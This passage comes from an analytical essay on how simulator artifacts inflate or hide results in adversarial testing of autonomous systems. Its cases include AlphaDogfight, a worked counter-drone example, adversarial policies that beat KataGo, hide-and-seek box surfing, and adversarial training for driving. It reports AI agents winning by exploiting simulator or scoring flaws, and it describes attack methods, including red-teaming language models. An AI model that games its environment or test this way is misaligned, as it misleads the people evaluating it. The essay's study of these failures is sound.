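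It is harder to tell which way the damage rule erred. Real shells take time to arrive, they scatter, and they run out. Somebody also has to decide when to fire, and Bell acknowledged that the cone spared Heron from having to teach that decision, which is difficult because useful examples are sparse. A short burst from a real cannon might miss completely, but it might also destroy an aircraft that the simulator would have counted as lightly damaged.

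There is better evidence that how the scoring rule treated range changed how the agents fought. Lockheed's engineers trained two shooting policies from the same starting positions with similar rewards. One policy got a larger reward for hits at shorter range, as in the official scoring, and it took aggressive shots that left it open to a counterattack. The other learned to hold a steady firing position when long-range hits were worth as much as close ones.

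The simulator in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) uses a different rule, in which damage accumulates at a constant rate and one second of it destroys an aircraft. Under that rule, the 800-knot pass would end at about 1,650 feet, and neither side would gain anything by closing to 500 feet.

In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Falco but lost 16–4 because its shots came from farther away. Under a flat rule, the match might have been close. That comparison comes from the losing team. Both agents would also have learned to fight differently if they had trained under a flat rule, which is why the definition of exaggeration requires retraining. Still, anyone with the recordings could roughly estimate the exaggeration by rescoring the same fights under a flat rule.

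Banger's setup was also unrealistic: he sat in a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose agent finished sixth, pointed out that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have differed in a setting they knew, though it still considered the simulator a good place to try out ideas (GTRI, 2020). But some of the unrealistic features helped Banger and made the agent look weaker than it was. In the last fight he pulled nine times the force of gravity, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*. In a real cockpit he would have been straining to stay conscious, which software does not have to do. He could also learn between fights, unlike the agents, and he had watched Falco's earlier matches.

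### Safety rules and the cost of a collision

During training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out firing nose to nose. The simulator enforced neither limit, and Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them. Since the limits would not apply in war, their absence from the simulator was not an artifact.

Banger thought the limits had still affected the result by shaping his habits. He was reluctant to put his aircraft where it might hit something, and he said the agent would exploit that. If other pilots carry the same reluctance into combat, it is a real weakness that different training might reduce.

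The simulation also left out the consequences of a collision. The 500-foot limit has a combat purpose as well as a safety one, because when a pilot destroys an enemy at very short range, the pilot's engine may suck in the wreckage. An official involved in later X-62A flights, which included head-to-head engagements, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that F-16 and F/A-18 units had suffered dozens of collisions over the past few decades.

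How much that danger should count depends on the aircraft. An air force might gladly trade a cheap uncrewed jet for a crewed fighter, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him. Falco's approach is a surprising but possible tactic for that kind of aircraft, but it looks much less attractive for one that carries a pilot or costs as much as an F-16. Lockheed's team made a similar distinction when it presented its own agent as better suited to situations where self-preservation matters most. Retraining in a corrected simulator, where a collision destroys both aircraft, would show whether the head-on charge was still worth the risk.

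### How much of the victory was real

Some of the agents' skill was clearly real. At the first trial, in November 2019, they had trouble flying the aircraft at all. By the second, two months later, Air Force pilots thought they recognised basic fighter manoeuvres. Pope and colleagues describe JSBSim as generally considered very accurate for aerodynamics, so the agents' skill at pointing an F-16 precisely probably owes little to errors in the simulated physics.

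Falco also performed well when its opponent tried a new tactic. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude, which counted as a loss, in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron then trained them not to do this. When Banger tried to drag the fifth fight down to the minimum altitude, Falco followed him without going below it.

Falco was not the only agent to beat a human. Lockheed's agent, one of four that came out ahead, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the instructor course. Because the four programs were built separately, the result is unlikely to be a fluke of Heron's training. However, all four fought in the same simulator, with the same perfect data and damage cone, against a pilot in the same headset, so their wins don't rule out an artifact of that shared setup.

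The exaggeration in Falco's 5–0 win cannot be calculated, because the trials did not include the rerun that would give w″. The rerun would have required noisy sensors, a gun with real ballistics, a penalty for collisions, and time for Heron to retrain the agent. A win rate of 100% cannot be an underestimate, so any error is in the agent's favour, but its size could range from negligible to very large. The trials are fairly good evidence for a narrower finding, that software given its opponent's exact position can aim an F-16 better than an expert human can.

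The trials were enough for DARPA's purposes. Its *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the goal as earning fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres quickly. Javorsek said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. Banger, who had just lost to the agent, said he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust its fine control. It was also useful to know that a small company had produced the agent in less than a year, whatever the correct win rate was.

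### From caveats to a claim about the enemy

The organisers were open about the limits. DARPA's announcement quoted Javorsek as saying the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment". The Next Web reported that he also called modelling and simulation "doomed to succeed" and said the agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" nobody had considered. DeMay and colleagues concluded that the best agents could beat expert pilots, but with unrealistic advantages such as perfect information.

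Seven months after the final, a broader claim appeared in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), a set of slides for a defence industry conference. One slide listed the 5–0 result and then called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The slide's title limited the finding to aspects of air combat, and the speaker may have added qualifications that the slide omits. But DARPA had developed these agents to fly beside American pilots, and Javorsek used their result as evidence about an enemy. The slide's conclusion also left out the perfect data, the cone and the restriction to one opponent with one gun. The conclusion may still turn out to be true, but the trials alone could not put it beyond debate.

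DARPA planned to apply the algorithms to surveillance, electronic warfare and decision-making, according to Aviation Today. General James Holmes, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, told the same publication that he wanted to try AI dogfighting first in the "red" squadrons that play the enemy against crewed aircraft. An agent that had learned to rely on perfect data would either have to relearn its tactics for that job or receive its opponents' exact positions from the training range. If it received the positions, its victories would exaggerate the threat in live training too.

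An effect on spending is harder to find. Javorsek's slide quoted Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who cited the "resounding victory" in September 2020 and said the simulations would lead to a contest between full-scale aircraft in 2024. But Esper specified that the dogfights had been virtual, and Air Combat Evolution was meant to end in live flights whoever won. The contest was already part of a five-year, $2 billion DARPA effort on military AI. DARPA's acting deputy director declared its tools ready for weapons designers in the speech opening the final event, before Falco fought Banger.

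## How artifact wins hide real weaknesses

Artifact wins can also make the system under test look safer than it is. An opponent rewarded only for winning repeats whatever tactic wins most often. If that tactic exploits a simulation artifact, the opponent seldom tries anything else, and a flaw that a real enemy would use may hardly appear in the test record.

Artifact wins can hide a real flaw even if red happens to find that flaw during training. Many training algorithms compare each result with red's recent average and make a choice more likely only if it did better. Once red wins 90% of its battles through an artifact, a tactic that wins 60% falls below the average, so training makes it rarer. A new tactic that would win 60% of the time after long practice might also win only 10% at first, so red will probably drop it before it improves.

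### A counter-drone defence with two gaps

Suppose a radar and several guns defend an airfield against small drones, and red wins a raid if any drone reaches the hangars. The simulator divides its map into tiles, and a programming error makes the radar lose any drone that flies along the seam between two of them. Red wins 90% of raids along the seam, although no such seam exists in the real world. The defence's slow-turning guns are a real weakness, and red wins 60% of the raids in which its drones exploit it by attacking from opposite sides at once.

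If training maximises the win rate alone, red will end up flying along the seam every time. Designers often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for keeping choices unpredictable. (It differs from the Dstl red force's curiosity bonus.) Red then divides its raids among the routes so as to maximise

Σ pᵢwᵢ − α Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of raids that use route i, wᵢ is that route's win rate, and Σ means the sum over all routes. The second term is the bonus. It is zero if red always uses the same route and largest if red uses every route equally often, and α sets its weight. The best choice makes each pᵢ proportional to

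exp(wᵢ/α).

How often red chooses one route over the other therefore depends on the gap between their win rates, divided by α. With α = 0.05, red splits its drones exp((0.60 − 0.90)/0.05) = exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025 times as often as it follows the seam, or in 2 to 3 of every 1,000 raids. A gap of 30 percentage points thus makes attacks on the real weakness about 400 times rarer than attacks that use the artifact. This estimate is generous because it assumes that red has already mastered both routes.

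### Four estimates from one test

Suppose testers run 1,000 raids. Red flies along the seam in 998 of them and wins 898. It splits its drones in the other two and wins one. An analyst notices the seam and works out which raids used it. The testers could now report any of four win rates:

| What the testers do | Calculation | Red's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every raid | 899 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Relabel artifact wins as losses | 1 / 1,000 | 0.1% |
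| Discard artifact wins | 1 / 102 | 1% |
| Correct the error and retrain red | New raids | 60% |

The 102 raids in the third row are the two split raids and the 100 seam raids that failed. Those failures still count in the defence's favour, although no real enemy could have flown the route.

Only the last row estimates what a real enemy could do. With the error corrected, red gains nothing by following the seam, so it learns to split its drones and wins 60% of the time. Counting every raid without correcting the error overstates the threat by 30 points, while relabelling or discarding the artifact wins understates it by about 59. If the defence must stop 80% of raids, it fails, because it stops only 40%. It also fails on the uncorrected count, but because of the artifact wins. Relabelling or discarding those wins makes the defence appear to pass easily.

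Careful people could easily make this mistake, because removing bad data is normally good practice. It works when faults occur at random and the remaining data still represent the whole. Here the error also determined which tactics red used, so the remaining raids don't represent what red would have done without it.

The frozen replay from earlier has the same limit. In the corrected simulator, the old policy would still follow the seam almost every time, so its win rate of about 0.15% would not measure how vulnerable the defence is.

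A statistician might prefer to drop every seam raid, including the failures. That leaves two split raids, of which red won one. The resulting 50% win rate happens to be close to the true 60%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Another 1,000 raids could easily provide less evidence, with an 8% chance that red would never split its drones and a 23% chance that it would never win by doing so. To estimate the 60% to within 10 points, testers would need about 92 split raids, and so about 37,000 raids in total. They could perhaps run that many in a fast simulator, but they would have little reason to do so unless they already suspected the weakness.

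A real weakness can hide another in the same way. But if the gap along the seam were real, engineers would repair the defence and test it again, and red would have to find something else. If the gap turns out to be a bug, the testers may discard red's wins without testing again.

### A measured case from the game of Go

Public military test records are too sparse to show a weakness hidden by artifact wins, so the best measurements come from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

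Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves, and it can check them by searching ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. The researchers kept KataGo fixed, like a system under test, and had the opponent play it repeatedly. The opponent could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began by playing randomly against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games.

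The opponent trained for only 0.3% as many steps as KataGo, then won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo's latest network playing without search. Without search, that network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Yet amateurs beat the opponent easily. It won by taking a small corner and scattering stones across the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured those stones, but it treated the game as won and passed. The opponent passed too, which ended the game, and the automatic scoring gave KataGo no credit for an area with enemy stones still in it.

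Go players objected that this was a technicality. At the end of a human game, the players agree which stones are dead and remove them, so KataGo would have won. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter attributed the result to an artifact of the scoring system. Others pointed out that people rarely run KataGo with so little search, and that more search stops the trick. The paper's own results support the point about more search, since the opponent's best win rate was 54% when KataGo used 64 visits per move and below 10% at 128.

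One of the researchers replied in the discussion that KataGo had trained under the experiment's rules. The researcher said that with enough search it could detect that passing would lose the game, so the fault lay in the network's evaluation without search. Some critics then withdrew their claim that KataGo had been playing by different rules. Another still doubted that this flaw matters much in a program designed to search. Wang and colleagues add in their paper that they had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass as a human would.

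Both sides have a point, because whether the scoring was an artifact depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to predict how KataGo would do against people, these are artifact wins, since the scoring misrepresents the human game. But the early pass is a real weakness if KataGo will play other programs under these rules with little search.

### What the passing trick had hidden

Wang and colleagues then closed off the technicality by changing KataGo instead of the scoring, the military equivalent of patching blue instead of correcting the simulator. The patched KataGo could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could no longer lose. The old opponent lost every game against it. When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, a new opponent learned to win by another method.

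| Opponent | KataGo version | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | Original | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Passing trick | Patched | 1,000 | 0% |
| Retrained | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| Retrained | Original | 1,000 | 100% |

The last row shows that the patch did not create the new weakness. The original KataGo already had it, but the first opponent's 999 wins had not revealed it. If the researchers had stopped at the second row, they could have reported a program that its attacker never beat.

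The retrained opponent lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Search is a much weaker defence here than it was against the passing trick. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Even at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end home hardware, the opponent won 72% of 50 games.

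KataGo's trouble with rings is a real weakness, because people can exploit it too. A Go expert on the research team studied the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players later used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

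The KataGo experiments only partly match the counter-drone example. The ring attack wins at least as often as the passing trick, so a lower win rate cannot explain why the first opponent missed it, but the ring attack was harder to learn. Training the second opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, so the extra computing may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. A military red force could still miss a weakness for the same reason if its training finds an easy artifact first and its designers stop when the win rate levels off.

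In a forum thread titled *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer recalled that people had discovered the weakness involving rings in about 2020 or 2021, and that other Go programs shared it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them. A tester who had asked the developer about suspected flaws might therefore have learned of a weakness that an opponent with a 99.9% win rate had not revealed.

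### New opponents after each defence

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions with rings on the board. According to a comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, such positions had been too rare in self-play for the network to learn them. The ring opponent soon did much worse, losing all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

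In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, retested after more than twice as much of this training. A new opponent using a larger, oblong ring beat the May 2024 KataGo in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. However, a newly trained attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits and in only 4% at 4,096. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring opponent.

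The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took few resources. A test that reuses an old opponent will therefore tend to give a reassuring result, even if other weaknesses remain.

One of their opponents found a flaw that did not involve rings. To encourage exploration, the researchers started its training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board forbids KataGo from recapturing. It beat the December 2023 KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence started from the same early version but still ended up using rings.

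In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer said that KataGo probably has many separate flaws in handling ring positions because these positions differ in so many ways. Once an opponent has found a flaw that works, it has little pressure to look for more, so any given opponent will probably find one or two, more or less arbitrarily, and miss the rest. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the series of slightly different rings that successive opponents used.

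By August 2026 KataGo had moved to a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says the new network's analysis is significantly stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. Researchers do not appear to have published an attack on it yet. The new network's strength in ordinary games is poor evidence that it is safe, since earlier versions were already stronger than any human when they lost to ring attacks. The 2024 transformer result is not decisive either, because that program was much weaker and had no special training against these attacks.

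### Rewarding variety among opponents

If an opponent settles on one tactic because only winning is rewarded, designers can also reward it for trying different tactics. The simplest way is to increase α, the weight of the exploration bonus. At α = 0.2, the drone opponent would use the real weakness in 18% of raids. But an exploration bonus also rewards red for trying things that never work. If the example included 100 more routes, all hopeless, red would try them in 48% of its raids and use the real weakness in less than 10%. Red's overall win rate would then depend on the size of the exploration bonus as well as the quality of the defence.

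Designers could instead train several opponents in turn and give each one a bonus b for using a route that none of the earlier ones used. The first drone opponent follows the seam. The second will split its drones if 0.60 + b exceeds 0.90, so b has to exceed 0.30. To expose a weakness that wins only 20% of the time, b would have to exceed 0.70. Testers have to choose b without knowing which weaknesses exist, and a large bonus may produce opponents that behave oddly without exposing any weakness.

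Quality-diversity search avoids that choice by comparing each tactic only with similar ones. Designers divide the possible tactics into categories by features such as altitude and the number of directions of attack. The algorithm keeps the most successful tactic it has found in each category, even if tactics in other categories do far better. In the drone example, it would keep the seam attack for raids from one direction and the split attack for raids from two, so testers would see both.

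Civil research offers some evidence for this. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) compared ways of training attackers that provoke language models into harmful output. A standard reinforcement learning method that rewarded only successful attacks came last on a combined measure of quality and variety. Every version of the quality-diversity method covered significantly more kinds of attack, even the simplest, which just maintained several attackers. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applied a similar search to groups of software agents, looking for varied situations in which their trained policies fail. That is closer to a military test, but neither project had to deal with a simulator that misrepresented a real weapon.

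The choice of categories is a serious limit, because designers need some idea of what makes two tactics different before they know what the tactics are. If designers sort drone raids only by altitude and number of drones, the seam attack and the split attack may fall into the same category. The algorithm then keeps the seam attack, because it wins more often, and the real weakness is hidden again. Categories can also be too fine. A Go search that sorted attacks by the size and position of the ring could fill hundreds of categories with versions of what people would regard as one weakness.

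Testing can also take a long time. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) points out that chance affects the results, so each candidate needs several trials, which can be slow in a robotics simulator. Measuring just one tactic in each of a thousand categories, with 100 raids per tactic, would take 100,000 raids. If each raid takes ten minutes on a test rig with real hardware, that is nearly two years of continuous running. The paper reduces the number of trials by using a neural network to predict results. The predictions are inaccurate at first and improve as the search supplies more varied data. Until then they add another source of error, and the search may favour tactics that the network has overrated.

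Tseng and colleagues found that the bottleneck in their nine-round defence was producing attackers, which took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that methods which train populations of strategies might find attacks like the rings automatically.

Even when a search for variety is feasible, its results are hard to interpret. A low win rate in one category may mean that the defence is strong there, or only that red has had little practice. The search also takes red into parts of the simulator that validators never compared with live data, so it will probably turn up more artifacts along with more real weaknesses. Testers would still have to tell the two apart before they could use any of the win rates.

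## How defended systems come to counter impossible tactics

When an autonomous system loses a test, engineers usually change the system. This improves it if red won through a real weakness, but if red won through a simulator artifact, the engineers may spend months teaching the system to resist a tactic that no enemy could use.

### From a lost test to a redesign

No public record appears to document how an artifact win led to the redesign of a military system, so the steps have to be inferred from ordinary engineering practice. In the earlier airfield defence example, red wins 90% of its raids by flying along a seam in the simulator's map.

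If the defence learned its behaviour, the engineers can retrain it against the opponent that beat it. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe the civil version, in which a self-driving car keeps training on the situations it fails. The usual name is adversarial training, and its goal is to find

max over b of (min over r of J(b, r)),

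where b is blue's policy, r is red's policy and J is the reward that blue can expect when the two meet. The engineers want the blue policy that does best against whichever red policy hurts it most. But the simulator computes J, so the most harmful red policy may be one that exploits the seam. Red follows the seam in nearly every raid, so blue would get almost no practice against drones that attack from opposite sides.

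The test result can also become a requirement. An official writes that the defence must track small drones along a certain line of approach, and the contractor adds a second radar to cover it. The requirement refers to drones and distances but not map tiles, so someone reading it two years later has no reason to suspect a programming error.

The engineers may instead change the rules of behaviour so that half the guns stay pointed along the seam. People make this kind of adjustment without being told to. By his fifth fight with Falco, Banger had changed how he flew to evade head-on attacks that worked partly because of the simulator's damage rule.

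All these changes take time and money, and a second radar costs far more than a software correction. They can also weaken the defence against tactics that a real enemy could use, because guns that point along the seam have further to turn when drones arrive from elsewhere. They can create new weaknesses too. For example, if engineers make the radar more sensitive so that it doesn't lose faint tracks near the seam, it may mistake birds for drones, and an enemy who notices could use cheap decoys to make the guns waste ammunition.

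### The hide-and-seek experiment

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, which produced the best-known demonstration of a defence against an impossible tactic.

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls in random places. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area and earned nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

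Both teams learned by self-play, and each new tactic put pressure on the other team to find an answer:

| Games played (approximate) | Team that adapted | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
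| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box surfing, their name for riding on boxes, worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore move both across the floor. A real person would have nothing to push against except the box. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not anticipated the tactic, and OpenAI wrote that agents quite often exploit a simulated environment in ways its builders did not intend.

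Box surfing is an artifact only if the game is meant to represent hide-and-seek between physical bodies. If so, the seekers won by exploiting an artifact, and the hiders adopted a precaution that would be useless against real seekers. The reward was enough to produce both behaviors, without anyone misreading a report or writing a bad requirement.

The precaution also took a lot of time. With nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider had fewer than nine time steps to reach and lock each object, and it still had to build a shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because small teams often ran out of time. They were studying tool use rather than simulator errors, and they did not measure how well box-locking hiders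 would do against seekers that could not surf.

Box surfing also appeared only in varied surroundings. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and kept everything else random, the agents reached four of the six stages. In the simplest arena, they reached two. A tester who makes a simulation richer to find more real weaknesses may also find more artifacts.

### What driving experiments add

Later experiments have measured the effect on ordinary performance, though the useful ones come from civil driving and not from military systems. Nie and colleagues trained simulated cars on recorded traffic in which they could alter the path of one other vehicle so that it attacked. Some cars faced no attacker. Others faced a crude rule-based attacker, or an attacker called CAT that looks for collisions with little regard for realism, or the researchers' own attacker, SAGE, which loses points for implausible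 driving. All the cars then drove through new scenes with SAGE's most aggressive attacks:

| Attacker in training | Collision rate | Route completion | Average speed, relative to no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 62% | 100% |
| Rule-based | 33% | 50% | 68% |
| CAT | 37% | 58% | 78% |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 102% |

The rule-based attacker was often unrealistic. In one comparison, its penalty for crossing road lines was seven times SAGE's. Cars trained against it collided less often than cars without that training, but they drove about a third slower and completed less of the route. Some of their apparent safety probably came from driving too cautiously. An autonomous supply truck that learned the same habit might survive more simulated ambushes but still fail to deliver its load on time.

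The scenes in the table used the attacker that SAGE's cars had trained against, which favoured those cars, but Nie and colleagues also tested the cars against the other two attackers. Cars trained against the rule-based attacker had the lowest collision rate against it, at 29%, but their route completion was only 56%, compared with 64% for cars that had never trained against an attacker. Against CAT, the completion figures were 57% and 67%. SAGE's cars also trained on a curriculum that made attacks gradually more severe and more frequent, so their results cannot be attributed entirely to realism.

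A milder dose of unrealism seems to do less harm. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, used the same simulator and asked what happens when training excludes "unsolvable" attacks, meaning those that no driving policy could survive. In symbols, they accept an attack r only if

max over b of J(b, r) ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum standard of safety. Nobody can try every b, so a scripted expert that knew exactly where every other vehicle would go stood in for the best possible driver.

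In ordinary traffic, cars trained without attackers crashed in 18.7% of test drives, compared with 16.0% for cars trained against CAT's unrestricted attacks and 14.8% for cars trained against only the solvable ones. Training against unrestricted attacks was therefore better than training against none, but the further gain from excluding unsolvable attacks is small enough to be chance, since results varied by one to three points between training runs. Excluding them did speed up training, bringing the crash rate below 16% after about 693,000 steps, compared with 950,000 with unrestricted attacks.

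Mei and colleagues warn that unsolvable attacks can make a car overcautious or make its training fail. Their own results show milder effects, perhaps because only about 4% of the original generator's attacks were unsolvable. CAT slightly reduced route completion in the table above and slightly raised it in the later experiments. Mostly the same people ran both studies, so the results are not independent. The effect of occasional unrealistic attacks remains uncertain, but the harm from the rule-based attacker was much clearer.

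Training may also work better when the data show how to escape each attack. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two driving systems on attacks paired with worked-out escapes, and their collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and from 37.5% to 19.2%. Performance in normal driving barely declined. The researchers also tried training on attacks that were not aimed at either system, where the example to follow was a recording of a car that did not react to the attack. The first system's collision rate fell to 19.1%, but the second's rose slightly to 38.8%.

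Some of the harm may be temporary. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), researchers continued training a driving system that had not previously broken a passenger-comfort limit, using 1,500 natural examples and 162 attack examples. Just after the attacks were introduced, the system broke the limit in seven of only 30 validation scenes (23.3%). Its comfort on natural data had recovered by the end of training, so a team that stopped early would have fielded a system that drove less smoothly.

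A military tester who borrowed the filter for unsolvable attacks would still miss some impossible ones, because the filter checks whether blue could have survived, not whether red could have attacked that way outside the simulator. A real car can cause a crash that nobody could have avoided, so an unsolvable attack can be realistic. Box surfing is impossible outside the simulator, but it would pass the filter because hiders can defeat it by locking the boxes. The seam attack would probably pass too, since a better-designed defence can stop many of the drones.

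### A safety margin against the impossible

An engineer could object that this does little harm. Bridge designers plan for heavier loads than they expect, and a defence that can stop an impossible attack should stop possible ones more easily.

The objection is sound when the artifact exaggerates a real threat without changing its nature. A data link that survives an unrealistically powerful jammer will normally survive a weaker one of the same type. The programme might waste money on such a link, but the blue column would be no easier to attack. Stopping drones on the seam, however, does not help slow guns deal with an attack from two sides.

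Suppose the airfield's engineers can afford one redesign. They can tune the defence against the seam or speed up the guns:

| Design | Red's win rate along the seam | Red's win rate from two sides | Worst case in the simulator | Win rate of a real enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Tuned against the seam | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tuned against the real weakness | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |

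A cautious tester picks the design with the lowest worst-case enemy win rate. That is the design tuned against the seam, at 60%, rather than the one with faster guns, at 90%. But a real enemy cannot fly along the seam, so it attacks from two sides and wins 60% of the time, as it would have against the original defence. Against the faster guns, it would have won 20% of the time. The money spent on tuning has bought no protection, even though the simulated worst case improved by 30 points.

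Red can win by exploiting either a simulator artifact or a real weakness. The tester has minimised the higher of red's two win rates, but only the win rate from the real weakness matters in war. A cautious tester is more likely to make this mistake, because the more alarming the artifact looks, the more of the budget the tester devotes to it.

### What happens when red trains again

Retraining red against the tuned defence can limit this harm. Red now wins only 30% of raids along the seam, so a retrained opponent would have good reason to attack from two sides, where it wins 60%. With the exploration bonus used earlier, that 30-point gap would lead red to attack from two sides in nearly every raid, exposing the real weakness. If the engineers could also afford faster guns, and the two changes did not interfere, red would win 30% of raids along the seam and 20% from two sides. The artifact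 would have caused one unnecessary redesign but left no lasting hole in the defence. In the Go experiments, a retrained opponent similarly found the ring attack after a patch had blocked the passing trick.

An opponent that cares only about winning will abandon the seam only if a, its success rate there, falls below w, its success rate when attacking on two sides. Suppose the tuning lowers a only to 65%, while w is 60%. Red keeps using the seam, and the tester sees a worst case of 65% and asks for more work on it. An exploration bonus would help, since red would then attack from two sides in about 27% of its raids, and anybody who sorted the raids by route would notice. Somebody who looked only at the total would see red winning about 64% and might never ask how. The hiders may have been in a similar position, with a defence that was too slow to stop box surfing from being worthwhile.

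Red can also fail to switch to the two-sided attack even when switching would improve its results, because training may discourage the attack before red gets good at it. Starting again with an untrained opponent reduces this risk but requires another full training run.

Robotics researchers have encountered related problems. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, warns that an attacker rewarded only for its victim's losses may stop improving, so the robot becomes good at resisting only one weak attacker. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, warn that training against stand-in adversaries can leave blind spots and make a robot too conservative. One common precaution, which *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) applies to driving, is to alternate between training the attacker and the defender, so that the defender does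 not overfit to a fixed pattern of attack. In the airfield example, this would work only if red learned the two-sided attack during one of its training turns.

With a deadline close, the testers may rerun the opponent that won the original test instead of retraining red. It would fly along the seam as before and win 30% of its raids instead of 90%. The programme would report that the defence now stops 70% of attacks, although a real enemy would still win 60% of its raids.

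## How the tested system's own exploits create false confidence

The airfield defence in the last example looked strong because the testers reran an old opponent. A system that learns can also earn a good score by exploiting the simulator itself. Suppose an autonomous supply column trains in a simulator that treats a marsh as firm ground, though real trucks would sink in it. Its reward depends on arriving intact, so it learns to drive across the marsh, where red's ambushes cannot reach it, and wins 85% of its battles.

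These are artifact wins, just as they would be if red had won them, but the distortion should be measured differently. When engineers correct the marsh, they should keep blue's policy frozen, because the armed forces will field the policy that passed the test, and let red retrain as it does for a threat estimate. The column might then win only 10% of its battles, because it keeps driving into the mud. If the engineers retrained the column as well, it would learn to use the road and might win 50%, but that figure would describe a system the programme could build rather than the one it tested.

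### Why a good score gets less scrutiny

When a system loses a test, the people who built it have good reason to look for a fault in the simulator, because the contractor may lose a contract and the programme manager may miss a deadline. When the system wins, nobody has that motive, and the result becomes evidence for fielding it.

This difference can bias a whole body of test results even if everyone is honest. Suppose simulator errors decide 100 tests, half in the system's favour and half against it. Testers investigate 80% of the losses and 10% of the wins, and always find the error when they do. That leaves 10 undeserved losses and 45 undeserved wins on the record, so the remaining errors favour the system by more than four to one. The percentages are invented, but the bias will appear whenever testers investigate a larger share of losses than of wins.

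Undeserved losses also do harm, since an armed force might cancel a good system and leave its troops without it. But someone usually disputes a loss. Unless a live trial exposes the fault behind an undeserved win, the troops who depend on the system may be the first to discover it.

### Armour on impassable ground

The clearest public military example comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes "artificial commanders" that learned to direct a blue force. The laboratory wanted to know whether such software could advise human commanders, so no fielding decision depended on the results.

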